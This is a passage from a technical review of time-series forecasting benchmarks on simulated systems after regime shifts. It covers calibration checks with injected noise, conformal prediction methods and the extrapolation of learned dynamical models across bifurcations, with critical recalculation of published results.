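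Someone who knows the current well knows less and less about the process's later position. Each step shrinks the expected position by a factor of 0.989, as the chances of being in either well slowly even out. The optimal error $h$ steps ahead is approximately

$$0.83 - 0.78 \times 0.989^{2h}.$$

The value starts below 0.1 and rises towards 0.83. The table compares its average with two simple rules and with Wang's results for the pretrained models. In the regime replacement, the process has the same new parameters but follows a different path.

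| Forecast after the shock | 64 steps | 192 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Always zero | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Always the centre of the current well | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Pretrained models, parameter shock | 0.53–0.63 | 0.88–0.98 |
| Pretrained models, regime replacement | 0.36–0.38 | 0.75–0.88 |

Before the parameter shock, all four pretrained models had an error of 0.047, close to the optimum for that process. After the shock, their errors at 64 steps averaged 0.59, a rise of 0.54. The optimal error rose by 0.37, so on an average path about 70% of the increase was unavoidable for any forecaster. The share is also about 70% at 192 steps.

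The remainder is real excess error, apparently because the pretrained models kept forecasting the current well at horizons where they should have moved towards zero. At 192 steps after the parameter shock, they did worse than a constant forecast of zero and about as badly as a forecast that the process will stay in its current well.

These shares are approximate because hops are rare and irregular. When 14 are expected, a series could easily have 10 or 18, and each extra hop spoils every forecast whose horizon contains it. On the regime-replacement series at 64 steps, all four pretrained models beat the average optimal error, so that path probably contained fewer hops than usual.

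PFNN was the only model whose error fell after the shock, from 1.47 to 0.84 at 336 steps in Wang's results. A forecast of zero would have scored about 1.4 before the shock and 0.83 after it. PFNN's Wasserstein scores were also nearly as high as its squared errors in both cases, as they would be for a flat forecast. PFNN evidently forecast something close to zero both times, and its error fell only because the wells had moved closer together. DLinear followed the correct well before the shock, but its error of 0.85 afterward is also about what a constant forecast of zero would score.

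### What to report

Both examples need more than one test path. Reducing the standard error of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck score from 9% to 1% would take about 75 independent paths. Simulating them takes almost no compute, and a pretrained model needs no retraining, so most of the added compute goes to the extra forecasts. Zhang and Gilpin use 20 starting points for each of 135 systems, which is enough for a reliable average over all the systems but leaves the result for any single system noisy.

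Comparisons between models should be paired, with both models forecasting the same paths. The experimenter takes the difference in their scores on each path and calculates the standard error from how much those differences vary between paths.

Studies should report excess error alongside the raw score and compute the optimal forecast from the equation the solver actually simulates, not the stated one. If the optimal forecast is available for every window, the squared distance between it and the model's forecast estimates excess error more precisely than the difference between their two noisy scores. For the model that is always 0.07 too high, this squared distance is the same on every path, about 0.005, so a single path would be enough to rank it correctly.

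## Adding known noise to test stated uncertainty

A forecast can include a statement of its uncertainty, such as an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside such intervals. A model is calibrated if its coverage matches the stated probability at every level, so that its 50% intervals contain half of the true values and its 90% intervals contain 90% of them. Coverage below the stated probability means the model is overconfident.

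A calibrated forecast can still be of little use. On the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck series, the best one-step-ahead forecast has a standard deviation of 0.21. A forecast that ignores the current value and always gives the long-run distribution has a standard deviation of 0.49. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second forecast's intervals are 2.3 times as wide. Coverage should therefore be read alongside interval width or a score such as CRPS.

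With real data, we can measure coverage, but we don't know how uncertain the model should have been. In the March 2026 benchmark, Wang adds Gaussian observation noise of known variance to simulated series and raises the variance step by step. Wang calls this noise titration, after the chemist's method of adding a reagent in measured amounts until something changes.

### The procedure

The experimenter simulates a clean path, then adds an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value, so the distribution of each measured value given the clean path is known. Wang uses $\sigma$ = 0, 0.25, 1 and 2 on the double well and the Rössler system. The model is not given $\sigma$, so it has to learn the noise level from the data.

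For each test window, the model has to supply a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the stated spread at every future step and how errors at different steps go together. Fern gives the matrix in the form $\Sigma = U\Lambda^2U^\top$. The columns of $U$ are directions in which the stated errors are independent, and the entries $\lambda_i$ of $\Lambda$ are the standard deviations in those directions. The next step is to whiten the forecast errors:

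$$z_i = \frac{\left(U^\top (y - \mu)\right)_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

If the forecast distribution is right, the $z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Four checks compare the $z_i$, or the original errors, with what a calibrated model would produce.

- **Probability integral transform.** If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution, $u = F(y)$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A U-shaped histogram of $u$ means that the stated spread is too small, and a hump in the middle means that it is too large.
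- **Interval coverage.** Wang counts how many true values fall inside the central 50% and 90% intervals.
- **Shapiro–Wilk test.** This tests whether the errors have the shape of a normal distribution, by comparing their sorted values with those expected from a normal sample.
- **Chi-squared check.** The sum $m = \sum_i z_i^2$ over $d$ directions should follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has a mean of $d$. If the model states half the true standard deviation, $m$ averages $4d$.

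Some models forecast by drawing random samples. Measuring the error from one sample instead of the forecast mean makes the chi-squared check misleading, because doing so adds the sample's randomness to the outcome's. Wang shows that $m$ then averages $2d$ even for a perfect model.

Wang applies the Shapiro–Wilk test separately to each of many dimensions, so some would fail by chance even with a perfect model. To limit these false alarms, Wang uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th is at most $0.05k/m$, and rejects the first $k$. Under the procedure's assumptions, at most 5% of the rejections are false alarms on average. The stricter Bonferroni rule would reject only p-values below $0.05/m$ and would miss more real failures.

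The pass rate also depends on the size of the test set. More test data make it easier to detect a small departure from normality, so the same model can pass fewer tests on a longer series. The standard test also assumes independent errors, but errors from overlapping forecast windows are not independent.

### Why shape and coverage belong together

Multiplying all errors by ten, or adding a constant to them, leaves the Shapiro–Wilk result unchanged. A model can therefore pass even if its predicted spread is far too small. Heavy observation noise makes the test easier to pass, because the errors then consist mostly of the Gaussian noise the experimenter added.

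Average coverage can be correct even when a model's stated uncertainty is wrong. For example, 50% intervals that contain every outcome in half of the windows and none in the other half have the correct average coverage. A distribution of the wrong shape can also have the right coverage at one level and the wrong coverage at another, so it helps to check more than one level.

Wang's results for Fern on the unshocked systems show why both are needed:

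| System and check | Noise 0 | Noise 0.25 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double well, 50% interval | 53.5% | 52.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |
| Double well, 90% interval | 90.8% | 90.6% | 60.0% | 33.8% |
| Double well, shape tests passed | 32% | 66% | 79% | 94% |
| Rössler, 50% interval | 94.5% | 63.5% | 26.3% | 13.8% |
| Rössler, 90% interval | 99.8% | 93.0% | 58.5% | 33.0% |
| Rössler, shape tests passed | 2% | 36% | 53% | 66% |

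On the double well at noise 2, Fern passes 94% of the shape tests, but its 50% intervals miss six outcomes in seven. Someone who looked only at the shape tests would conclude that Fern improves as the noise grows.

The first Rössler column has no correct value because the system is deterministic, so without noise the ideal interval has zero width. Fern's coverage of 94.5% only means that its intervals were wide compared with its small errors.

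At noise 0.25, the double-well intervals are close to correct. Wang describes coverage at this noise level as near-perfect, but the 50% intervals on the Rössler system contain 63.5% of the outcomes, so they are clearly too wide.

The parameter shocks make little difference. With the shock, Fern's 90% coverage falls from 90.6% to 87.1% on the double well at noise 0.25, and from 93.0% to 91.0% on the Rössler system.

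### A limit on the stated spread

Wang interprets the low coverage at high noise as a collapse of the model's learning. The coverages themselves allow a check, because they show how large a spread the model must have stated. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $\tau$ and the model states $s$, the coverage of its 50% interval is

$$c = 2\Phi\!\left(0.674\,\frac{s}{\tau}\right) - 1,$$

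where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For 90% intervals, 1.645 replaces 0.674. On the double well, $\tau^2$ is about $0.047 + \sigma^2$, the sum of the process's own unpredictability and the added noise. On the Rössler system, the noise alone gives a lower limit for $\tau$. Solving for $s$ gives:

| System | Noise | Spread needed | Spread stated, from 50% intervals | Spread stated, from 90% intervals |
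| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double well | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Double well | 1 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Double well | 2 | 2.01 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Rössler | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Rössler | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rössler | 2 | 2.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The stated spread hardly changes when the noise doubles from 1 to 2. It is also nearly the same for two systems with very different dynamics, whose typical swings differ by a factor of almost four. This suggests that the model's output has a ceiling. If Fern had only failed to predict the dynamics, it could still have learned a larger spread from its errors, which its training objective rewards.

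Wang limits Fern's scales $\lambda_i$ to between 0 and 5.5 and mentions this limit as a possible reason for the overconfidence. If the model's random inputs had a variance of 1, its largest possible standard deviation would be 5.5, which is more than enough for noise of 2. In the earlier Fern paper, however, Wang uses inputs with a variance of 0.1, which lowers the maximum to $5.5 \times \sqrt{0.1} = 1.74$. That would still be ample at noise 1. If the program instead multiplies the standard deviation by 0.1, the maximum is 0.55, and the 50% intervals should cover about 28% or 29% of outcomes at noise 1 and 15% at noise 2. The observed values are 26% to 27% and 14%.

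It is unclear from the paper whether the later experiments kept this setting, so the exact source of the ceiling remains a guess. Raising the limit and rerunning the test would settle it. A higher limit should restore most of the coverage if the model has only reached its ceiling, but should have no effect if the model has lost the dynamics.

The CRPS values are also evidence against a collapse. On the Rössler system at noise 2, Fern scores 1.58 at a horizon of 192 steps. A perfect forecast of the clean path with the correct spread would score $2/\sqrt{\pi} = 1.13$, and a forecast that ignored the current state and always gave the system's long-run distribution would score roughly 2.5. Fern's score is closer to that of the perfect forecast.

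For the double well at noise 2, a forecast with the right mean but a stated spread of 0.54 has an expected CRPS of about 1.36, compared with 1.14 for the optimal forecast. Fern scores 1.41, so its narrow intervals could account for around four-fifths of its gap from the optimum. Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, scores 1.26 and stays about 10% above the optimum at all four noise levels. The comparison between the two models is loose because Wang tested Fern on three trajectories per training seed and Chronos-2 on only one.

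Wang also proposes lowering the noise to find a model's resolution limit. If the errors look like the injected noise at $\sigma = 0.001$ but not at 0.0001, the limit is 0.001. The published runs test no noise levels between 0.25 and zero, so they are too coarse to locate the limit. On clean Rössler data, Fern's typical error at 192 steps is about 0.13, so tests at 0.1 and 0.05 would probably have been informative.

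### Does noise make a forecast better?

Wang's most surprising result is that Chronos-Bolt, another pretrained model, has lower error on the Rössler system when noise is added. At a horizon of 192 steps, its mean squared error falls from 107.7 without noise to 44.3 at noise 0.25 and 24.7 at noise 1. Wang explains that the model copies patterns from its context window, and that smearing the target with noise happens to bring it closer to the copied pattern.

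This cannot be the reason. For a fixed forecast $f$, a clean future value $y$ and independent noise $\varepsilon$ with mean zero,

$$E(f - y - \varepsilon)^2 = E(f - y)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

Noise on the target always increases the expected squared error, by 0.06 at the first noise level and 1 at the second. Given the published values, the error against the clean future must have fallen to about 44.2 at the first level and 23.7 at the second. Either the noisy context led the model to make different forecasts, or the tests used different paths.

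Both explanations are possible. The noise-free value matches the one in Wang's main benchmark, but according to an appendix, the titration runs used other settings, with a single trajectory and a single draw of the noise for each Chronos model. A test segment covers so few turns of the Rössler system that a different trajectory alone could change the average considerably. The 336-step context covers just over half a turn. If that context is smooth, a model might extrapolate a steep rise much too far, while noise could hide the rise and produce a flatter forecast.

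The squared error falls by more than three-quarters, while CRPS goes from 2.38 without noise to 2.10 at noise 0.25 and 2.58 at noise 1. Squaring gives extreme misses far more weight, so removing a few very large errors could explain most of the fall in squared error. The CRPS values also contradict Wang's statement that both pretrained models get steadily worse on this system as noise increases.

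A better-controlled experiment would forecast the same paths from clean and noisy contexts, and score each set of forecasts against both the clean and the noisy future. Comparing the two contexts would show whether noise in the input helps. Changing only the target from clean to noisy should add $\sigma^2$ to the mean squared error, apart from sampling error, so this comparison would also check the code.

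### What "exact" means here

Wang describes the tests as exact because the target distribution is known to be normal, with variance $\sigma^2$ around the clean path. That is true for someone who knows the clean path, but a model has to infer the current state from a noisy context window, so its correct forecast also includes the uncertainty about that state.

In a chaotic system, this additional uncertainty grows. Suppose someone knows the Lorenz equations and sees 336 measurements of all three variables, with noise of standard deviation 1. Old measurements help little in finding the current state along the direction in which errors grow, because states that are now far apart were once very close together. By a rough calculation, the window is only about as informative in that direction as 55 measurements of the current state, which leaves an error of $1/\sqrt{55} \approx 0.13$. After 336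 steps, this error has grown about 21-fold to 2.8, or 1.6 per variable. Together with the measurement noise, this gives a correct standard deviation of about 1.9. After 720 steps, the forecaster knows hardly more than the invariant measure, and the correct standard deviation is about 8.6. A model that stated only the noise level of 1 would be badly overconfident.

The cloud of possible states also changes shape. Once it spans the boundary between trajectories that stay in one wing and trajectories that cross to the other, it splits, and no normal distribution describes it well.

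Error growth matters little for the Rössler system in Wang's tests, since errors increase by only about 14% on average over 192 steps. The double well is more affected because its clean path depends on future random pushes that nobody can know from the context. After the parameter shock, a long-range forecast should have two peaks, one near each well. With noise of 0.25, a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance would have a 50% interval from −0.64 to 0.64, which would contain only about 23% of outcomes, and a 90% interval that would contain about 98%. A model that made this forecast would fail the coverage test because of the distribution's shape, even though an objective based on a normal distribution drives the model towards that mean and variance.

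The coverage test and the probability integral transform remain valid here. Both compare the stated distribution with the observed outcome, so they work for any continuous outcome, whether or not its distribution is normal. For the shape and chi-squared tests, an experimenter can replace the normal target with the distribution of an ensemble of simulations consistent with the noisy context.

The known noise is still useful because a correct forecast of a noisy measurement must have a standard deviation of at least $\sigma$, whatever the system and horizon. Fern's spread of 0.52 to 0.54 at noise 2 is therefore too small by a factor of at least 3.7, which we can tell without knowing the optimal forecast. On real data, the same low coverage could equally come from a change in the process or from faulty measurements.

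### The comparison with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds prediction intervals to any forecasting model. The basic version sets aside some calibration data and records the absolute error of each forecast the model makes on it. With 99 errors, the 90th smallest gives the half-width of a 90% interval for the next forecast. The method guarantees at least 90% coverage if the calibration and test data are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of them would be equally probable. Time series generally violate this condition even without a shift, because neighbouring values depend on each other.

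EnbPI, from *Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020), trains several copies of a model on resampled data and measures the error at each training point using only copies that did not train on it. It builds prediction intervals from these errors, replacing the oldest with recent ones as new values arrive. The copies are never retrained, so they will eventually describe the process badly if the dynamics change substantially, as *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) points out.

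Wang tested EnbPI on the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process whose mean moves from 0 to 0.5. EnbPI's nominal 90% intervals covered 67.5% of outcomes, compared with 85.3% for Fern's own intervals. Wang attributes the low coverage to the shift, which breaks exchangeability.

The shift alone cannot easily explain such low coverage. A forecaster who never noticed the change and always stated the correct long-run interval around the old mean would still cover 76% of outcomes with noise of 0.25, or 73% with no added noise. At the 0.25 noise level, the interval is $\pm 0.90$, and the outcomes have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.55. EnbPI did worse than this forecaster, although half of its training data came from the new regime and the test segment contains no further change.

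Wang's settings may have contributed. Wang used five copies of the model, while Xu and Xie recommend 20 to 50. With five, about 10% of the training points appear in every resample, so no copy can measure their error independently. Wang also resampled the data in blocks of 48 steps, shorter than either forecast horizon in the benchmark. If these were blocks of forecast windows, neighbouring blocks shared many target values. A copy could then have trained on values that were meant to be held out from it, and its errors would look too small.

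There is also no control run without the shift. If EnbPI covered only about 67% there too, the shift would not be the cause. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It compared several methods on more than 3,000 series of monthly sales without injecting any shocks, and EnbPI still covered less than 90%, though the sales data may contain shifts of their own.

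Nor does the result contradict EnbPI's theory. For independent errors, Xu and Xie prove that the coverage differs from its target by at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(16T)}{T}}$$

plus a term for errors in the fitted model. For Wang's $T = 17{,}500$ training steps, the first term is 0.32. The theorem would thus allow a coverage of 58% even for a perfectly fitted model and no shift. Xu and Xie present it as a worst case, and in their own simulations the coverage was almost always close to the target.

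Wang's confidence intervals for coverage, 66.8% to 68.3% for EnbPI and 83.7% to 87.0% for Fern, are probably too narrow. The 2,500 test steps carry only as much information as a few hundred independent values, so the measured coverage of a correct 90% prediction interval would have a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points. EnbPI's shortfall from 90% is still far too large to be due to chance, and Fern's, at 4.7 points, is probably real.

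### Conformal methods for changing data

EnbPI is the only conformal method in the comparison, and it assumes that the model's errors are stationary. Several others aim specifically at data that change. The best known is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. It adjusts the error rate $\alpha_t$ used to construct each interval:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

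where $\alpha$ is the target rate, 0.1 for 90% intervals, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next interval. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

If $\alpha_t$ reaches zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ never falls far below zero. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and the 2,500 steps of Wang's test segment, the miss rate for forecasts one step ahead can exceed 10% by at most 0.44 percentage points, for any data. For forecasts 64 steps ahead, the feedback arrives 64 steps late and the limit rises to just under 3 points. Coverage of 67.5% over the whole segment would have been impossible at either horizon.

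The method may have to state uselessly wide intervals to meet the guarantee, which also holds only on average. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) explains that such methods miss too often just after a change and then compensate with intervals that are too wide. Its own method, CPTC, tries to anticipate changes by using a model of switching regimes to estimate which regime is active. It keeps a separate record of errors for each regime and combines the intervals of the most probable ones. This would suit the switching linear process, where the same two rules recur, but would help less with the first shock of a new kind.

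AgACI, DtACI and RetroAdj build on ACI and aim to respond faster. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), which introduces RetroAdj, attributes slow adaptation partly to the usual practice of leaving earlier predictions fixed when new data arrive. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) presents a successor to EnbPI designed to better handle errors that depend on each other. It predicts the size of the next error from recent ones, but in Sabashvili's sales data its coverage fell even further short of 90% than EnbPI's. ACI and a simple method that keeps a separate set of errors for each forecast step both reached the target, and the simple method gave the best balance of coverage and width.

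Weighted methods change how much each past error counts. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two kinds of weights. The first favours calibration points that resemble the test data, and is valid if the inputs have changed but their relation to the outcome has not. In a simulated system, this means new states under the same equations. The second gives recent errors more weight and is meant for gradual drift, where the equations may be changing.

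Researchers can use a known system to test all these methods on the same shocks and plot their coverage against the number of steps since the change. Methods that rely on feedback cannot help at the first step. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) notes that an unexpected shift can move the outcome so far that the interval will almost certainly miss it.

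## Models trained in one regime and tested in another

A model's accuracy in forecasting a new regime depends partly on how much information about that regime it receives. In Wang's shock tests, half of the training data came from the new regime. Other studies give the model only a short sample from the new regime, or only the new value of a parameter.

### When the training data include both regimes

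The largest differences between the seven models in Wang's shock tests came on the Rössler system. These are the mean squared errors at a horizon of 336 steps:

| Model | No shock | Parameter shock | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fern | 0.019 | 0.036 | 1.9-fold |
| ModernTCN | 0.47 | 1.64 | 3.5-fold |
| TimeMixer | 1.03 | 3.49 | 3.4-fold |
| PatchTST | 2.45 | 10.02 | 4.1-fold |
| DLinear | 5.42 | 28.74 | 5.3-fold |
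| Koopa | 11.94 | 25.07 | 2.1-fold |
| PFNN | 21.05 | 28.09 | 1.3-fold |

DLinear's error was 285 times Fern's before the shock and about 790 times Fern's after it. Wang stresses the later figure and treats it as a sign of brittleness, but most of that gap reflects how well the two models forecast the Rössler system before the shock. Fern's error nearly doubled, about the same proportional increase as Koopa's. PFNN's error rose the least because it was already high before the shock, at about 20, which is roughly what a constant forecast at the mean would score.

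Even these increases may have little to do with the shock. In a separate set of runs, Wang tested four of the models on the unshocked Rössler system, with a shorter simulation and different training settings. At the same horizon, Fern scored 0.083, TimeMixer 15.0, PatchTST 24.0 and DLinear 34.3, all worse than their scores after the shock in the table above. Wang rightly warns against comparing the two sets of runs directly, but the change in settings evidently mattered more than the shock.

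DLinear's errors in those runs are inconsistent across horizons. Its error was 34.3 over 336 steps but only 8.3 over 720. A 720-step forecast begins with the same 336 steps, and if DLinear had forecast them equally badly, they alone would have brought the average to $34.3 \times 336/720 = 16.0$. DLinear fits each future step separately, so forecasting more steps should not improve the early ones. PatchTST's errors are inconsistent in the same way. The training or evaluation must have differed between the two horizons in a way that changed DLinear's error on the early steps by a factor of about two or more.

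On the random systems, the errors mostly reflect how unpredictable the system is. Wang does not report the expected error of always forecasting zero for the switching linear process, but we can calculate it from the published settings by tracking the average of $x^2$ under each rule from one step to the next.

| Switching linear process | Error of always forecasting zero | Errors of the seven models |
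| --- | --- | --- |
| No shock | 3.0 | 2.0–4.5 |
| Parameter shock | 2.2 | 2.2–2.6 |
| Regime replacement | 6.1 | 4.1–9.6 |

Six of the seven errors fell after the parameter shock because the process had become less variable. None of the models did noticeably better than a forecast of zero. After the regime replacement, the variance was twice its original value, and four models did worse than a forecast of zero.

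On the seasonal process, PFNN's error rose from 1.85 to 10.83 after the parameter shock, but the shock also made the cycle much larger. The variance of the series, calculated from the published settings, rose from 1.81 to 10.7, so PFNN did about as well as a constant forecast of zero both before and after the shock. PFNN predicts each value from the current one alone, which is not enough to tell whether the cycle is rising or falling. Five of the other models had errors between 0.355 and 0.380 after the shock, close to the lowest achievable error of 0.34.

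When the forcing $F$ in Lorenz-96 rose from 8 to 9, Fern's error increased from 5.19 to 9.56. This was the largest proportional increase of the seven models, but Fern's error was still the lowest. A model that forecasts well starts with a low error, which can grow by a larger proportion when the system becomes harder.

Wang writes that Fern was best in 19 of the 21 synthetic scenarios, but in the published results another model had a lower squared error in at least four: the unshocked double well, Chua's circuit after the regime replacement, and the switching linear process both without a shock and after the parameter shock. The evidence that Fern forecasts smooth chaotic systems better than the other six models is still strong. To show that Fern also handles change better, Wang would need to compare each model with a copy trained only on the new regime.

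### Predicting behaviour at an unseen parameter value

A model with no data from the new regime can still learn how the system's behaviour varies with a parameter and extrapolate. Several groups have done this with reservoir computers, recurrent networks whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training fits only the output layer. They give the network the control parameter (the one that varies between regimes) as an extra input and train it on time series from several parameter values. They then set that input to a value outside the training range and let the network run.

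In 2021, Jason Kim and colleagues trained a network of this kind on Lorenz data from below the onset of chaos and used it to extrapolate across the bifurcation. Ling-Wei Kong and colleagues used a similar design the same year to predict critical transitions and system collapse. Both approaches require knowing which parameter is changing and its value for every training series. For example, an ecologist who sees a fish population behave differently may not know which of a dozen rates has shifted.

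Dhruvit Patel and Edward Ott (2023) extrapolated past the tipping point in systems whose dynamics change over time. Trede and colleagues object that such models tie the dynamics to time, so researchers cannot use them to explore parameter values independently of time. They add that Patel and Ott rely on how trajectories behave near a critical point, and that this behavior may not be visible in every dataset.

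*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring et al., 2024) proves that a flexible model without suitable built-in assumptions will not, in general, learn to predict a part of the state space that its training data never visited. For example, a Lorenz system can have both resting states and a chaotic attractor. If every training trajectory comes to rest, a network could match the true equations wherever the data went and still have no chaotic attractor. Its training error would be zero, as it would be for a network that is correct everywhere, so the training error can't distinguish the two.

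Assuming the right form of equation removes this ambiguity. Three quadratic equations in three variables have 30 coefficients in total, and noise-free trajectories that come to rest are normally enough to determine them all. Those coefficients also fix the behaviour everywhere else. Likewise, data with the parameter $\rho$ up to 22.5 cannot determine what happens at 30 unless the model includes an assumption about how $\rho$ enters the equations.

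### Three ways a learned model differs from a physical system

Trede and colleagues look for assumptions weak enough to suit many systems. They start from hierarchical models, which learn a whole family of related systems at once. System $j$ gets its own network weights,

$$\theta^{(j)} = \theta_c + l^{(j)}\theta_v,$$

where all systems share $\theta_c$ and $\theta_v$, and the feature $l^{(j)}$ is a single number, or a few, that training finds for each system. Earlier work had found that these features often line up with the true control parameter, sometimes in a straight line, although nobody had told the model its value. That suggests an easy way to extrapolate: continue the line and read off the weights for a new system. In practice it usually failed, and the models needed retraining on data from the new regime. Trede and colleagues trace the failures to three mismatches between the models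 and real systems.

Too many of the network's weights depend on the feature $l$. In the Lorenz equations, $\rho$ appears in only one of the nine entries of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives), but in the network a change in $l$ can alter every entry. Suppose the model has the correct dependence on $\rho$ plus a small spurious part $\hat J_\perp$, and that $l = \alpha\rho$. The error in the Jacobian is then $\alpha\rho\hat J_\perp$, which grows in proportion to $\rho$. By a standard theorem on matrices, this error can shift the eigenvalues by up to a fixed multiple of its size. The eigenvalues determine whether a resting state is stable, so the shift can move a bifurcation or create one that the real system does not have.

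In the Lorenz system, oscillations around the resting states die out at a rate of only 0.07 per time unit when $\rho = 22.5$, and they stop dying out at $\rho = 24.74$. An error of just 0.03 in the decay rate would shift the predicted bifurcation by about one unit of $\rho$.

The proof assumes that training leaves the spurious part undetermined, which is not quite right. The error $\alpha\rho\hat J_\perp$ is also present inside the training range, so a large error would make the training fit noticeably worse. The argument works for errors that are too small to notice in training or that lie in directions the training trajectories seldom explore.

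As a remedy, Trede and colleagues write $\theta_v$ as a product of two small matrices and add a penalty on the absolute values of its entries. The penalty pushes most of the entries to zero, so the feature affects few weights. They leave $\theta_c$ unpenalised because it does not interact with the feature.

**One feature controls both where a resting state is and how stable it is.** A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Let the model's rate of change be

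$$\dot z = (w_c + l\,w_v)\,z + h_c + l\,h_v.$$

The bracket sets how quickly the state moves towards or away from rest, and the resting state is at

$$z^* = -\frac{h_c + l\,h_v}{w_c + l\,w_v}.$$

As $l$ grows, $z^*$ approaches the constant $-h_v/w_v$, but the resting states of the real Lorenz system have height $\rho - 1$, which grows without limit. Trede and colleagues prove a similar result for networks. If the feature grows as the correct Jacobian requires, the resting state can move only logarithmically with some activation functions and must stop moving with others.

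Their solution, feature splitting, uses one feature, $l_{\text{dyn}}$, to control the weights that affect the Jacobian and another, $l_{\text{pos}}$, to control only the additive terms that shift the whole flow. In the example, $l_{\text{pos}}$ replaces $l$ in the numerator and $l_{\text{dyn}}$ replaces it in the denominator, so $z^*$ can grow as far as necessary. Two features that both act on all weights do not have the same effect, because they add freedom that the training data do not constrain.

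However, the theorem concerns very large parameter values. For a moderate extrapolation, Trede and colleagues show only that the model's curve cannot match the true one exactly, and the error could be small.

**Discrete time bends a straight line.** Many of the equations in question depend linearly on their control parameter $p$, so that the Jacobian is $J_0 + pJ_1$. A recurrent network does not learn these equations directly. It learns the jump from one recorded state to the next, a time $\Delta t$ later, and the Jacobian of that jump contains the extra term

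$$\tfrac12\, p^2 J_1^2\, \Delta t^2.$$

A model whose weights change linearly with its feature cannot reproduce a quadratic term. Neither sparsity nor feature splitting helps, so Trede and colleagues derive a limit on how far to trust the extrapolation. If the learned Jacobian is $\hat J_0 + l\hat J_1$, they compute

$$R(l) = \tfrac12\left(\hat J_0 - I + l\hat J_1\right)^2$$

and accept only values of $l$ for which the size of $R(l)$ stays below a chosen tolerance. This is a cautious rule, since $R(l)$ also includes constant and linear terms that the model can represent perfectly well.

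The two test systems cannot show whether the rule works. In the Lorenz system, $J_1$ has one nonzero entry, which is off the diagonal, so $J_1^2 = 0$ and the troublesome term vanishes. The first term with $\rho^2$ comes at order $\Delta t^3$, and with $\rho = 35$ and $\Delta t = 0.01$ it is less than 1% of the main term $\rho\Delta t$. In the other system, the control parameter does not appear in the Jacobian, so $J_1 = 0$. A proper test would need a parameter that affects a diagonal entry, such as a decay rate.

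### Extrapolating across the onset of chaos

The simpler of the two tests uses the Selkov equations, a model of oscillations in the breakdown of sugar by cells:

$$\dot x = -x + ay + x^2y, \qquad \dot y = b - ay - x^2y.$$

Trede and colleagues fixed $a$ at 0.1 and trained on 15 values of $b$ between 0.8 and 1.1, where the system always comes to rest. They kept the training trajectories short, at 5 time units, so that most of the data would come from the approach to rest. They then tested on values of $b$ from 0.8 down to 0.3.

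The bifurcations in this system occur exactly where $b^2 = \tfrac12\left(1 - 2a \pm \sqrt{1 - 8a}\right)$, which gives $b \approx 0.79$ and $b \approx 0.42$. When $b$ is between these values, the system oscillates forever; otherwise it comes to rest. The first bifurcation is only 0.01 outside the training range, so predicting it takes little extrapolation. Predicting the second is more impressive, because its distance from the training range is greater than the width of that range. Models with feature splitting predicted both bifurcations, while models without it, including those with two unrestricted features, did much worse outside the training range. Adding the sparsity penalty made no consistent difference.

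For the Lorenz test, Trede and colleagues used the standard $\sigma$ and $\beta$ and trained on 16 evenly spaced values of $\rho$ from 5 to 22.5. For each value they simulated ten trajectories of 50 time units from random starting states, 800,000 steps in total. They tested on trajectories of 200 time units at 30 further values from 22.5 to 35. This range includes the onset of chaos at about 24.06. The main model was a neural ODE, a network that outputs the rate of change, which a solver then integrates. They trained ten copies of each version.

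Each model was scored on the local minima and maxima of its first coordinate, collected after the initial transient. The score was the Wasserstein distance between this collection and the true system's, which works even when one system is at rest and the other is chaotic.

Inside the training range, the models did about equally well with and without the sparsity and rank constraints. The unconstrained models failed at the onset of chaos, while the constrained ones stayed close to the true system far beyond it. Feature splitting alone did not prevent the failure, but combining it with the constraints gave the lowest error. A recurrent network showed the same contrast at $\rho = 29$, where the constrained version produced a chaotic attractor and the unconstrained version came to rest.

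This is an advance on a hard problem, but the test is easier than "trained on resting states, predicts chaos" might suggest. The Lorenz system has transient chaos once $\rho$ exceeds about 13.9. Eight of the 16 training values are above this threshold, and the training data include the transients. At the top of the range, some trajectories probably moved chaotically for most of their 50 time units. The models were therefore very likely trained on chaotic motion, and had to predict that it never ends at higher $\rho$. The Selkov test is cleaner in this respect because its training data contain no lasting oscillation or anything resembling one.

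Like Wang's Wasserstein score, this one ignores timing, so the test measures long-run behaviour rather than forecasting skill.

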